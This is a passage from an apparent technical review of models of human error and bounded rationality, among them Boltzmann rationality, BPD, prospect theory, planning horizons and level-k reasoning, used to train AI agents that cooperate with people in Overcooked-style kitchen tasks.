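Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each recording lasts about three minutes, or about 1,200 timesteps. Laidlaw and Dragan measured cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the model gave to what the person did), so lower is better. A model that gave all six actions equal probability would score log 6, or 1.79.

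Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The BPD predicted them nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned model, even though it could learn only from the current game and the cloned model had been fitted to a separate set of human recordings from the same kitchen.

Boltzmann rationality failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. The game runs at nearly seven timesteps per second, too fast for people to act on every one, but a model that assigns value to every timestep rarely predicts that a cook will stand still. When the researchers left out the "stay" actions, Boltzmann rationality did better, although the BPD and the clone still beat it. On the remaining actions, the BPD's most likely guess was right slightly less often than the clone's.

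They also trained a transformer on random policies that ignored the reward. With the "stay" actions included, it predicted about as well as the clone and the BPD, apparently because it had learned to keep predicting "stay". Without them, it predicted poorly. A few moments of observation are enough to learn that a person often stands still, but predicting where she goes next requires some idea of her goal.

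Changing α gives more direct evidence for persistent errors. The BPD predicted people better in all three kitchens with α = 0.2 than with α = 1, which means people were more consistent than the flatter prior implies. Laidlaw and Dragan also show cases where a player returns to the same state several times in a game and makes the same poor move each time. The BPD learns to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting a different one.

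### Working with people

To test collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents with partners from each model, then paired the agents with a cloned human proxy for 1,000 games from each starting position. Agents trained with Boltzmann partners tended to do poorly. Those trained with BPD partners did better in all three kitchens and came close to agents trained with a clone, except in Forced Coordination, where they fell behind the clone-trained agents.

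The result supports training with partners who make persistent errors, but no real person took part. The result also gives little support to the idea that the agent must learn each person's habits as they play. The researchers trained some agents with a memory of what the partner had done, and these performed about the same as agents without one. They suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. Another possible reason is that the test partner was a clone that blends many players, so it may have few strong habits to discover.

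Ordinary partner pools already contain persistent errors. A half-trained partner in fictitious co-play makes the same mistakes in game after game because its policy no longer changes. Laidlaw and Dragan describe the BPD as essentially an infinite population of policies. The BPD differs from a pool mainly in weighting its members by return instead of taking whatever policies a training run produced. They didn't compare it with fictitious co-play or MEP, so their experiments don't show whether that weighting helps an agent cooperate.

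### Two changes to the formula

A single precision implies that a person is equally careful everywhere. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function of the state, β(s). A cook might have a precision of 3 beside the pots and 0.5 near the serving counter. If the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, she chooses it 95 percent of the time at the pots but only 62 percent at the counter.

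This can locate a person's weak spots, but it doesn't describe the clockwise cook, because it gives two equal routes a 50 percent chance each at every precision. The ambiguity between precision and reward also arises separately in each state, so not caring about a place looks the same as being careless there in a single person's data. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share one reward and differ in their precision. He recovered the right values from simulated players in a small grid but did not run his planned experiments with human data.

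Bobu and colleagues address a problem that comes from Luce's axiom. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good, Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of 50 percent. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly the same as the one already there, each of the four gets 25 percent, so the probability of going left halves even though the left path has not changed. In a kitchen, the open floor on one side of a counter can offer many equally short paths, while a narrow gap on the other side offers only one.

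Their model, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

p(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of all paths to it).

The three paths on the right then share the weight of one, and the chance of going left stays at 50 percent.

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to choose paths on a small map. With one path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another 37 people saw the map with three paths on the right, and 41 percent of them went left. That differed significantly from the 23 percent predicted by Boltzmann rationality (p < .05), but not from the 47.5 percent predicted by LESS (p = .4). With 37 people the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the LESS prediction.

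It also can't separate random errors from persistent ones, so a formula can describe a group correctly and still be wrong about every person in it. If 41 percent of a group of 37 people always go left and the rest always go right, one choice from each would give the same result as 37 people who each have a 41 percent chance of going left.

### Tests since 2025

Newer work with other tasks also finds that people depart systematically from reward-based models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares models of people who build structures, either alone or with an AI assistant. Models trained to pursue the reward had very high cross-entropy on real human actions and finished the structures much faster than people did. Behaviour-cloned models predicted people considerably better. Like the "stay" actions in Overcooked, some of this gap probably reflects how fast people work.

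*AssistanceZero* also finds that a clone with memory predicts people better than one that sees only the current state. If people all acted on one shared policy with fresh random errors, knowing their past actions would not improve predictions based on the current state. The clone could be using its memory to recognise different kinds of people or to track changes in one person's behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show which.

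In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), pairs of people played 41 unfamiliar games. A model of a casual player, called the Intuitive Gamer, generally predicted their moves more accurately than a model of an expert or a random player. Beginners therefore play more like someone using a simpler method than like an expert who sometimes slips. Unlike a clone, a model of that method can predict a beginner's mistakes in a game with no recorded play.

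Researchers still simulate people with random errors. *MindZero* (2026), which presents a method for inferring people's goals as they act, uses a simulated human with a Boltzmann temperature of 0.01. Temperature is 1/β, so the precision is 100, and an action worth 0.05 more than the alternative has a 99.3 percent chance of being chosen. During evaluation, the simulated human also takes a random action 15 percent of the time, to imitate human unpredictability. Nearly all of its mistakes are therefore independent slips. A helper that does well with this partner can handle random errors, but it hasn't been tested with someone who repeats the same mistake.

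### The same habit as a taste or an error

The clockwise cook also fits the hidden-reward model. If she gets 2 extra points for every clockwise trip, she will always walk clockwise even if she is a fully competent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that recordings of her behaviour can't show whether she prefers walking clockwise or is making a persistent error.

The two descriptions can predict different behaviour once the kitchen changes. Suppose a new counter makes the clockwise route longer, so that a cook loses 1 point each time she takes it. If her preference for going clockwise is worth 2 points per trip to her, she still goes that way, for a net gain of 1 point. If the longer route loses her 3 points, she switches. A cook who walks clockwise without thinking about it may carry on in both cases.

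Raising the stakes has a similar effect. If each soup is worth five times as much, the detour loses 5 points instead of 1, and the cook with the 2-point taste gives it up. With a precision of 1, the chance of randomly taking the worse route also falls, from 27 percent to 0.7 percent. An unnoticed habit could survive, though higher stakes might make the cook pay attention and discover the quicker route. A cook who switches might have had either a taste or a habit, while one who keeps taking the detour when the stakes are high probably has a habit, unless her taste is very strong. Telling her that the other way is quicker could be a better test, since a cook who was making a mistake would then have a reason to change, unlike one who enjoys the walk.

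The BPD doesn't fully capture this kind of habit. It gives lower probability to policies that lose more reward, so habits that lose a lot of reward are also rare under it. And because Laidlaw and Dragan compute a separate distribution for each kitchen, what the model learns about a cook in one kitchen doesn't carry over to the next. A hidden reward for walking clockwise does carry over, but it may give the wrong prediction. If the cook's habit is really to turn left as she walks away from the pot, she will go clockwise when the pot is on the outer wall but anticlockwise when it is on the central counter.

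Neither Laidlaw and Dragan nor Yu and colleagues tested whether people's habits survive a change of layout or higher stakes. The answer would affect which partners an agent should train with. If a researcher uses the clockwise reward to train a new partner in a kitchen where that route is slow, the partner will learn to go the other way once the detour loses more reward than going clockwise adds, and the agent will get no practice with a cook who keeps taking the long way round. To provide that practice, the researcher needs a partner whose error persists even when it loses a lot of reward. Such a partner is easier to build when the error has a known cause, such as a mistaken belief about which route is shorter.

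## Short planning, mistaken beliefs and attitudes to risk

A model that gives an error a cause starts from a perfect planner and changes one part of it. The perfect planner works out V(s), the total reward it can expect from each state s, by repeating a calculation known as the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) · [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')].

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaging over the states that might follow. It keeps the highest total and repeats this until the values settle, then takes the best action in every state.

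In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan sort biases by the part of this update that each one changes.

| Part of the update | Change | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | The person picks better actions only more often (Boltzmann rationality) | A cook sometimes takes the slower route |
| P, the effects of actions | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are | A cook expects the narrow gap to be clear |
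| R, the reward | Losses count for more than gains | A cook avoids any soup that might go wrong |
| Adding rewards up | Only the best single moment counts | A cook prefers one big order to several small ones |
| γ, or the number of updates | Later rewards count for little or nothing | A cook ignores ingredients that are far away |

### Planning a few steps ahead

A short-sighted planner can start with every value at zero and stop after h updates. It then counts rewards up to h steps away and ignores all later ones.

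Suppose a practice game ends when the cook picks up an ingredient. Onions are three steps away and tomatoes are eight. An onion is worth 1 to her and a tomato is worth 2, but she looks only five steps ahead, so walking to the tomatoes seems to her to be worth nothing. An agent watching her thinks it equally likely that a tomato is worth 2 to her or that she dislikes tomatoes and values each at −1. With a precision of 1 and no discounting, the chance that she picks an onion is as follows.

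| What the agent assumes | If she likes tomatoes | If she dislikes tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| She plans all the way | 27% | 88% |
| She looks five steps ahead | 73% | 73% |

The cook picks onions in five games in a row. An agent that assumes full planning multiplies its odds that she dislikes tomatoes by 88/27 after each game and ends up 99.7 percent sure of it. An agent that knows her planning horizon stays at 50 percent, because in this kitchen she would behave the same way whether or not she disliked tomatoes. It would have to see her within five steps of a tomato to learn anything about her preference.

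The mistake makes the agent less helpful. It could help this cook most by leaving tomatoes on a counter near her, but an agent that is sure she dislikes them has no reason to try. Training with partners who have a hidden reward against tomatoes would lead to the same mistake, since those partners refuse tomatoes at any distance.

Researchers can easily add a short-sighted partner to a pool by lowering γ when they train it. With HSP's γ of 0.99, a reward on the eighth step keeps 93 percent of its value. At 0.5 it would keep less than 1 percent, while a reward on the third step would keep 25 percent. A lower γ shrinks later rewards gradually rather than removing them after a fixed step, so a cook who wanted tomatoes badly enough would still make the trip.

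### Plans that people abandon

Some people can see the distant reward, set out for it and then change their minds. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. Ordinary discounting shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each extra step of delay, so the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks it much more over the first few steps than over later ones, which makes nearby rewards especially tempting.

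Say that k is 1, an onion is worth 4 and a tomato is worth 10. The onions are three steps away, and the tomatoes are five steps further along the same route. At the start, the onion counts as 4/(1 + 3) = 1.0 and the tomato as 10/(1 + 8) = 1.1, so the cook heads for the tomatoes. When she reaches the onions, the onion counts as 4 and the tomato as 10/(1 + 5) = 1.7, so she takes an onion.

Evans and his co-authors call this cook naive, because she plans as if her later self would weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated cook foresees the temptation, so if an equally short route avoids the onions, she takes it and reaches the tomatoes. Formally, the two differ only in the delay they use to predict their own future choices. The naive planner keeps counting the delay from the present, while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero at each future step, as will actually happen when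 she gets there.

The researchers applied the model to a person walking through a small town with two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. Over three trips, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking a detour that avoided the nearer doughnut shop. Under a model without time inconsistency, these trips implied that the person preferred doughnuts. Under the full model, the probability that the person preferred the café was 0.59, because the model could explain the two doughnut trips as giving in to temptation and the detour as avoiding it.

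They then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent also inferred a preference for the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. But even that would be some evidence against people just counting choices, since the count favoured doughnuts by two to one. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's past or beliefs explained single trips more often by a false belief or an ordinary preference than by temptation. Observers may therefore infer temptation only when they already have some idea of what the person wants.

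### How long people search

A fixed horizon treats all short-sighted people alike. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead infer how much thinking each person does. They write the chance of an action as

P(a|s) = Σ_b p_i(b) · P(a|s, R, b),

where b is the budget, such as the number of steps searched, and p_i(b) is how often person i uses that budget. The last factor is the chance that a planner with reward R would choose a if it had to stop after b steps. The method fits R and the budgets together to a record of people's choices.

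Many search methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point, so with these methods trying every budget takes no longer than trying only the largest. For example, a program that searches 20 steps ahead produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way.

Boltzmann rationality can't reproduce the effect of a small planning budget, because it makes the probability of an action depend on the action's true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. If two mazes have equally long paths to the exit but one has many more dead ends, the Boltzmann formula predicts equally good choices in both, while a person with a small planning budget does worse in the maze with more dead ends.

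Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated walkers in a maze, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It predicted 44 percent of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model and 16 percent for a model that gave every walker a budget of 20 steps. This mainly confirms that the fitting works, since the walkers followed the same model that the researchers were fitting.

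The method's advantage was much smaller with real people. On records of human chess games, it predicted 44.17 percent of moves when it fitted budgets by the player's rating. The best earlier approach, which adjusts how far a player relies on search instead of on typical human moves, predicted 43.77 percent, and a network that only imitated human moves predicted 42.06 percent. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out, inferred budgets helped by 0.1 points when pairs were grouped by skill, but did worse than a Boltzmann model by 0.8 points when rounds were grouped by difficulty.

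The fitted budgets are more informative than these accuracies. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move, as one would expect if they measured how much players think. An agent in a kitchen could use a cook's budget to decide when to help. A cook with a small budget might benefit more from a hint at the start of a long route than from help at the end. Jacob and colleagues suggest hints of this kind for people in mazes.

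The model is limited as a source of training partners because each person draws a new budget for every decision. A cook who uses five steps half of the time and ten steps otherwise would sometimes set out for the tomatoes after drawing ten, then lose track of them after drawing five. Her errors persist only if nearly all her draws are the same.

### Acting well in a world that works differently

A person may also plan perfectly well with wrong ideas about what her actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the Boltzmann formula but replace the real transition probabilities P with the person's beliefs about them, P̂. The value of an action becomes

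Q(s, a) = Σ_s' P̂(s'|s, a) · [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where V also follows from those beliefs. The method looks for the Q and P̂ that make the recorded actions most likely, and adds a penalty for any gap between the two sides of the equation.

The method requires recordings of several tasks in which the person's goal is known. With only one task, it could infer that the person believes every action leads straight to the goal, which would explain anything she did. The known goals serve the same purpose as the known rewards that Shah and colleagues needed to learn people's biases.

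In one simulation, a user steered a dot with arrow keys as if each key set its speed. The keys actually changed its acceleration, so the dot kept moving when the user expected it to stop, and it overshot the target or swung back and forth around it. The method correctly inferred the user's mistaken belief.

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires three engines to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, and their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, a program used this belief to work out where the player expected each key press to send the craft, then fired whichever engine would bring it closest to that place under the real physics. The program didn't need information about where the player was trying to land.

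With this help, people landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < .0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < .0001). They also switched between actions more quickly, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is strong evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that people had false beliefs. A player who understands the physics but reacts too slowly would look like someone who expects a slower game. The assisted craft moved 30 percent more slowly on average, which would help a slow player whatever she believed, and the experiment had no condition that only slowed the craft down. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much effort.

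False beliefs have an advantage over tastes and random slips in modelling training partners, because the behaviour they cause persists when rewards rise. Suppose a cook always walks clockwise because she believes that way is shorter, when it takes four more steps. Making soups worth five times as much doesn't change her route, since it gives her more reason to take the one she thinks is quicker. A researcher could produce this partner by training it in a kitchen where clockwise is shorter and then moving it to the real one without retraining. The main weakness is that people learn. Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed, which suits a machine that remains unintuitive after practice, but a cook who tries the other route once may switch to it for good.

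### Leaving things out of the plan

Simplified planning has a theory of its own. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person first chooses which parts of a task to think about and then plans as if nothing else existed. They call such a selection c a construal and give it the value

value of c = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real one, and |c| is the number of things the person has to keep in mind.

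Suppose a delivery is worth 20 points, and the effort of remembering a counter takes off 1 point. If a cook forgets a counter that blocks her way, she bumps into it, and the delay reduces the value of her plan to 17. Remembering it gives 19, so it is worth the effort. A counter on the far side of the room doesn't affect her plan, so remembering it would lower the total from 20 to 19, and she leaves it out.

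To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and asked afterwards how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally reported being more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include (χ²(1, N = 84) = 23.03, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). Because people could simply be noticing whatever is close to their route, a further experiment with 78 people used obstacles far from the best route but important for choosing it. When the researchers fitted the memory results with this theory and ten rival predictors together, removing the theory worsened the fit more than removing any rival. The evidence is good, although it concerns what people remembered and not how well anyone could work with those people.

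On its own, the theory describes someone who ignores only what is safe to ignore, give or take a point. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add habits of attention, so that the chance of a construal is proportional to

exp(value of c + H(c)),

where H(c) raises or lowers the appeal of including particular kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may have a habit of ignoring ice. In their small driving game, a car that moves on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, and hitting a parked car loses 100 points. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice (−10) drove over the harmless first patch but avoided the second, which was next to parked cars. With a strong habit (−100), the driver crossed both.

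Banerjee and colleagues then tried to infer the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers from their driving. They recovered habits about traffic cones, which lose a driver only 10 points, more accurately than habits about parked cars. The danger of a parked car usually outweighs any habit of ignoring it, so drivers with different habits behave alike. This makes it harder to understand a driver, but is less of a problem for predicting her, because a habit that rarely changes what she does rarely surprises anyone else on the road.

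Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, argue that engineers should take models like these from psychology. A useful model of people has to predict accurately and apply to situations where nobody has collected data. Models that assume perfect rationality apply to any situation, but people aren't perfectly rational. Psychologists' lists of biases are more accurate, but each bias describes particular situations, and it is hard to know which will have the strongest effect in a new one. Ho and Griffiths favour resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Ho's construals are an example, because the same formula gives a prediction for any maze.

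They also describe what happens when data is plentiful. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, entrants had results for 90 pairs of gambles, and psychological models tended to beat standard machine learning. With over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with much less data. Records of people playing Overcooked are closer to the first case, and a clone trained on them is of no use in a kitchen with a different layout. The argument for borrowing from psychology therefore seems strongest for agents that have to work in new kitchens. However, Ho and Griffiths admit that there is no ready-made model of human behaviour for engineers to use.

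### Losses and long shots

Distances and walls involve no luck. When they do face uncertain rewards, people often pass up the option with the higher average, and cumulative prospect theory is the standard account of how. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built it into a robot's model of its partner. The theory distorts both rewards and probabilities. A reward R has the subjective value

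v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^β for losses.

With α and β below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. With λ at 2 and α equal to β, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. A probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a separate setting and has nothing to do with discounting. When γ is 0.7, a 5 percent chance counts as about 11 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 86. When there are several possible outcomes, the theory ranks them and weights each by how much it adds to the cumulative probability. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using these distorted totals.

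In the robot experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21. Most people built the stable tower. A Boltzmann model can't predict this, because with two options it never gives the one with the lower average reward more than a 50 percent chance, at any noise level.

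Prospect theory predicts the stable tower only for some parameter values, because its two distortions have opposite effects here. Overweighting the 20 percent chance of success makes the unstable tower more attractive, while flattening large gains makes it less so. With γ and α both at 0.7, the stable tower is valued at 8.1 and the unstable tower at 6.7. With α raised to 0.9, the unstable tower is valued higher, at 16.9 against 14.8. Kwon and colleagues fitted these parameters to people's choices and found a far closer match than with a Boltzmann model, but they measured the match on the same choices they had used for fitting.

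The driving survey is a somewhat better test because it varied the odds. Thirty people decided whether to stop at a yellow light and be fined for returning a rental car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. When the light had a 95 percent chance of turning red, both models fitted people's choices well. When the chance was 5 percent, most people still stopped, although accelerating was better on average, and only the prospect-theory model fitted.

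Ten people then built towers with the real arm, after ten practice rounds each. They chose the stable tower in 75 percent of the trials. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to plan again. With the prospect-theory model, teams finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05) and the arm travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Kwon and colleagues also report the difference in distance as significant at the .05 level, although a two-sided test gives a p-value just above .05. People also rated the work as more efficient with this model (p < .05).

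The robot with a better prediction of its partner got in the way less, but the experiment doesn't show that it needed prospect theory to do so. A robot that had counted which tower people built in the practice rounds would also have reached for the right cup, as would one that assumed they had a hidden reward for stable towers. Prospect theory should predict better than either if the odds or the prizes change, but the people in the laboratory saw only one set of odds and prizes.

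### When a bias reveals a preference

All these biases make people earn less reward, but a known bias can also make a person's preferences easier to infer, as it did with the optimist near the hole. Chan, Critch and Dragan found this for many kinds of bias.

The cook with the five-step horizon can reveal more about her tastes than a perfect planner would. If she valued a tomato far more than an onion and planned perfectly, she would fetch the tomato whether or not she liked onions, and an agent watching her would learn nothing about her taste for onions. But the tomatoes are beyond her five-step horizon, so she takes an onion if she likes onions at all and otherwise has no reason to. Her choice therefore shows the agent whether she likes them.

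Chan, Critch and Dragan studied simulated people, since nobody can assign a bias to a volunteer or look up her true reward.

 They measured how much behaviour reveals by the mutual information between the reward and the policy:

I = H(reward) − H(reward | policy).

H is entropy, so the first term is the observer's uncertainty before learning the person's policy, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Human irrationality* proves that in some tasks a perfect planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a biased planner's reveals it completely. Even Boltzmann noise can make a policy more informative. A perfect planner who prefers tomatoes, whether by a little or a lot, always picks them. A noisy cook with a known precision of 1 picks them 73 percent of the time if the difference in value is 1, and 95 percent if it is 3, so the frequency of her mistakes shows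 how strong her preference is.

In 20 small random tasks, every bias except prospect theory had at least one setting at which an observer with the correct model learned more about the reward than from a perfect planner. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the reward harder to infer.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver merged into traffic with one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer gave the true reward a probability of about 25 percent, no better than a guess. When she planned three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the figure rose to about 50 percent. (Both figures are geometric averages, which follow from the reported log losses of 1.383 and 0.690.)

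*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* reaches a related conclusion about uncertainty.

The 2021 analysis covers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Harder decisions make this trade-off easier to identify, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, a cook who can always tell whether a soup is ready doesn't reveal whether she would rather serve it too early or wait too long.

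The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan, Critch and Dragan had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it often did worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The same happens in the tomato example, where the probability that the agent assuming full planning gives to the truth falls from 50 percent to 0.3 percent after five games.

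The observer's model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing the two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a low γ, also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out of the model. An agent might therefore need only a rough idea of how its partner errs, although it would still have to identify the kind of error.

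### Prediction and joint play

Most of the evidence for these models comes from predicting or interpreting the behaviour of people acting alone. In the cup-stacking and Lunar Lander studies, a machine did work with real people, 22 in all, and chose its actions using a fitted model of the person. Neither study trained an agent with a varied pool of simulated partners. Studies that do this with short-sighted or mistaken partners, and then test the agent with people, are hard to find even among papers from 2025 and 2026.

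The kitchen with the faraway tomatoes would suit such a study. One group of training partners could dislike tomatoes, another could like them but look only five steps ahead, and a third could like them but believe the tomato box is empty. All three would leave distant tomatoes alone, so an agent couldn't tell them apart by watching. It could learn more by putting a tomato on the counter beside its partner. A partner from the first group would leave it there, while one from either of the other groups would probably use it. This test takes only a few steps, and an agent that trained with all three groups would have a reason to learn it. An agent that had met only the first group would learn never to bring a tomato.

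## Partners who adapt to the agent

A non-adaptive partner's actions depend only on the current state. A non-adaptive cook can pick up a tomato that the agent has just left beside her, but she can't remember what the agent did a minute ago, learn its habits or change her own because of them. HSP's biased partners are all non-adaptive, but the people who learned to stay out of the way of Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did adapt.

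### Two cooks and two rounds

Suppose that in each round, one cook must fetch onions and the other must fetch a dish. If both choose the same job, they collide and the round earns nothing. Otherwise they deliver one soup. They then return to their starting positions and play a second round. Half of the agent's training partners always fetch onions, and half always fetch dishes.

In the first round the agent can only guess. After a collision it knows which kind of partner it has, so it does best to change jobs. This earns an average of 1.5 soups over the two rounds, half a soup in the first and one in the second. If the agent is instead paired with a person who also changes jobs after a collision, both switch and they collide again. If they don't collide in the first round, both keep their jobs and don't collide in the second either, so the average total is 1 soup.

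| After a collision | Partner keeps her job | Partner changes her job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes its job | 1.5 soups | 1 soup |
| Agent keeps its job | 1 soup | 1.5 soups |

Adding more non-adaptive partners doesn't help. Let p be the chance that a partner fetches onions, which is the same in both rounds because the starting state is the same. If the agent has seen her fetch onions once, the chance that she does so again is

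E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p],

where the averages run over the pool. This is never lower than E[p], the chance before the agent saw anything. In a pool balanced between the two jobs, a partner who has just fetched onions is therefore always at least as likely as not to fetch them again. No mixture of non-adaptive partners can teach the agent to expect a switch.

Yu and colleagues' theorem does not cover people who adapt to the agent. They point out that participants told to score highly may simply adapt, so they counted what each player did as well as the points. Such adaptation can make a poor agent look good, as may have happened in Distant Tomato when people gave up on tomato soup.

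### Levels of reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a standard way for game theorists to describe how real players respond to one another. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong set out in 2004, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Level j gets a weight proportional to τʲ/j!, where τ is the average level in the population. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects a 40 percent chance (1/2.5) of meeting a level-0 player and a 60 percent chance of meeting a level-1 player.

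In the two-round kitchen, a level-0 cook always keeps her job. A level-1 cook changes jobs after a collision because she assumes that her partner won't, so two level-1 cooks collide twice. A level-2 cook keeps her job and lets her partner change. With the 40–60 mixture of level-0 and level-1 partners, she expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3 soups from keeping her job and 1.2 from changing. A cook who responded only to level 2 would change jobs, as a level-1 cook does, so the agent needs to be right about its partner's level, and reasoning further ahead isn't an advantage in itself.

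Researchers first tried these ideas in zero-shot coordination for a different purpose, to stop agents from inventing private conventions. They tested them in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that neither level-k reasoning nor cognitive hierarchies gave high scores when independently trained agents played together. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, traced the failure to training the levels one at a time. Their level 0 makes random legal moves, so its moves carry no hidden message. But when they trained the levels in sequence, the level-5 agent scored 22.8 out of 25 with the level-4 agent it had trained with and only 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs, because it had learned the quirks of one fixed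 partner.

Training all the levels together raised the second figure to 23.2, because each agent had to adapt to a changing partner. With a bot that imitated moves from about 209,000 human games, the level-5 score rose from 13.0 to 15.9. An extra agent trained with the whole hierarchy reached 16.6. Cui and colleagues didn't test their agents with people, and a bot that imitates recorded moves may not adapt as a person would.

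### Training with partners who adapt

Training two agents with memory together may not teach them to adapt to new partners. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a kitchen where two cooks can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that neither cook can cross, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without speaking. Agents trained together succeeded every time with their own partners, but only 18.75 percent of the time with partners from other training runs. Some of these new pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad.

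NestRL instead trains in three steps:

- Level 0 consists of three scripted cooks, each of which always makes one particular salad.
- Level-1 partners train with all three scripts. They have a memory, and they learn to work out which salad the script is making and help with it. Biswas and colleagues trained ten of these for the next step and kept ten others, from different random starting points, for testing.
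- The level-2 agent trains with the first ten level-1 partners. Their networks no longer change, but their behaviour still depends on what the agent has done.

A partner with frozen weights can still adapt to the agent if it has a memory and has learned to use it. The agent's problem is then an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state consists of the state of the kitchen and a model of the partner, which includes the partner's beliefs about the agent. Exact calculation with such nested beliefs is intractable, so NestRL uses a recurrent network to compress the history of play into a vector, and the policy acts on that vector and the current observation.

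Theory also supports fixing the order in which players adapt. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game. They also prove that agents trained level by level don't develop private signals. An agent that plays as well as possible with several fixed partners, none of whom uses a private signal, can't depend on one itself. The proof assumes that one policy can do as well with every partner as a specialist would. This is seldom exactly true, since an agent that must wait to see which salad its partner is making loses time.

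The theorem seems to conflict with the Hanabi result, where frozen partners encouraged private habits. The two probably differ because each Hanabi agent trained with a single frozen partner, whereas NestRL uses three scripts and then ten trained partners.

Biswas and colleagues also applied their training method to five earlier designs for agents that adapt to their partners, to separate the method's effect from that of the network design. The table gives success rates with held-out level-1 partners, over rounds of five games with the same partner.

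| Agent design | Trained with scripts | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design improved, some more than NestRL's own, so the benefit comes from the partners rather than from a particular network. Each design had its own test partners, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The same procedure also produced both the test partners and the training partners, a weakness that Wang and colleagues warned about in *ZSC-Eval*.

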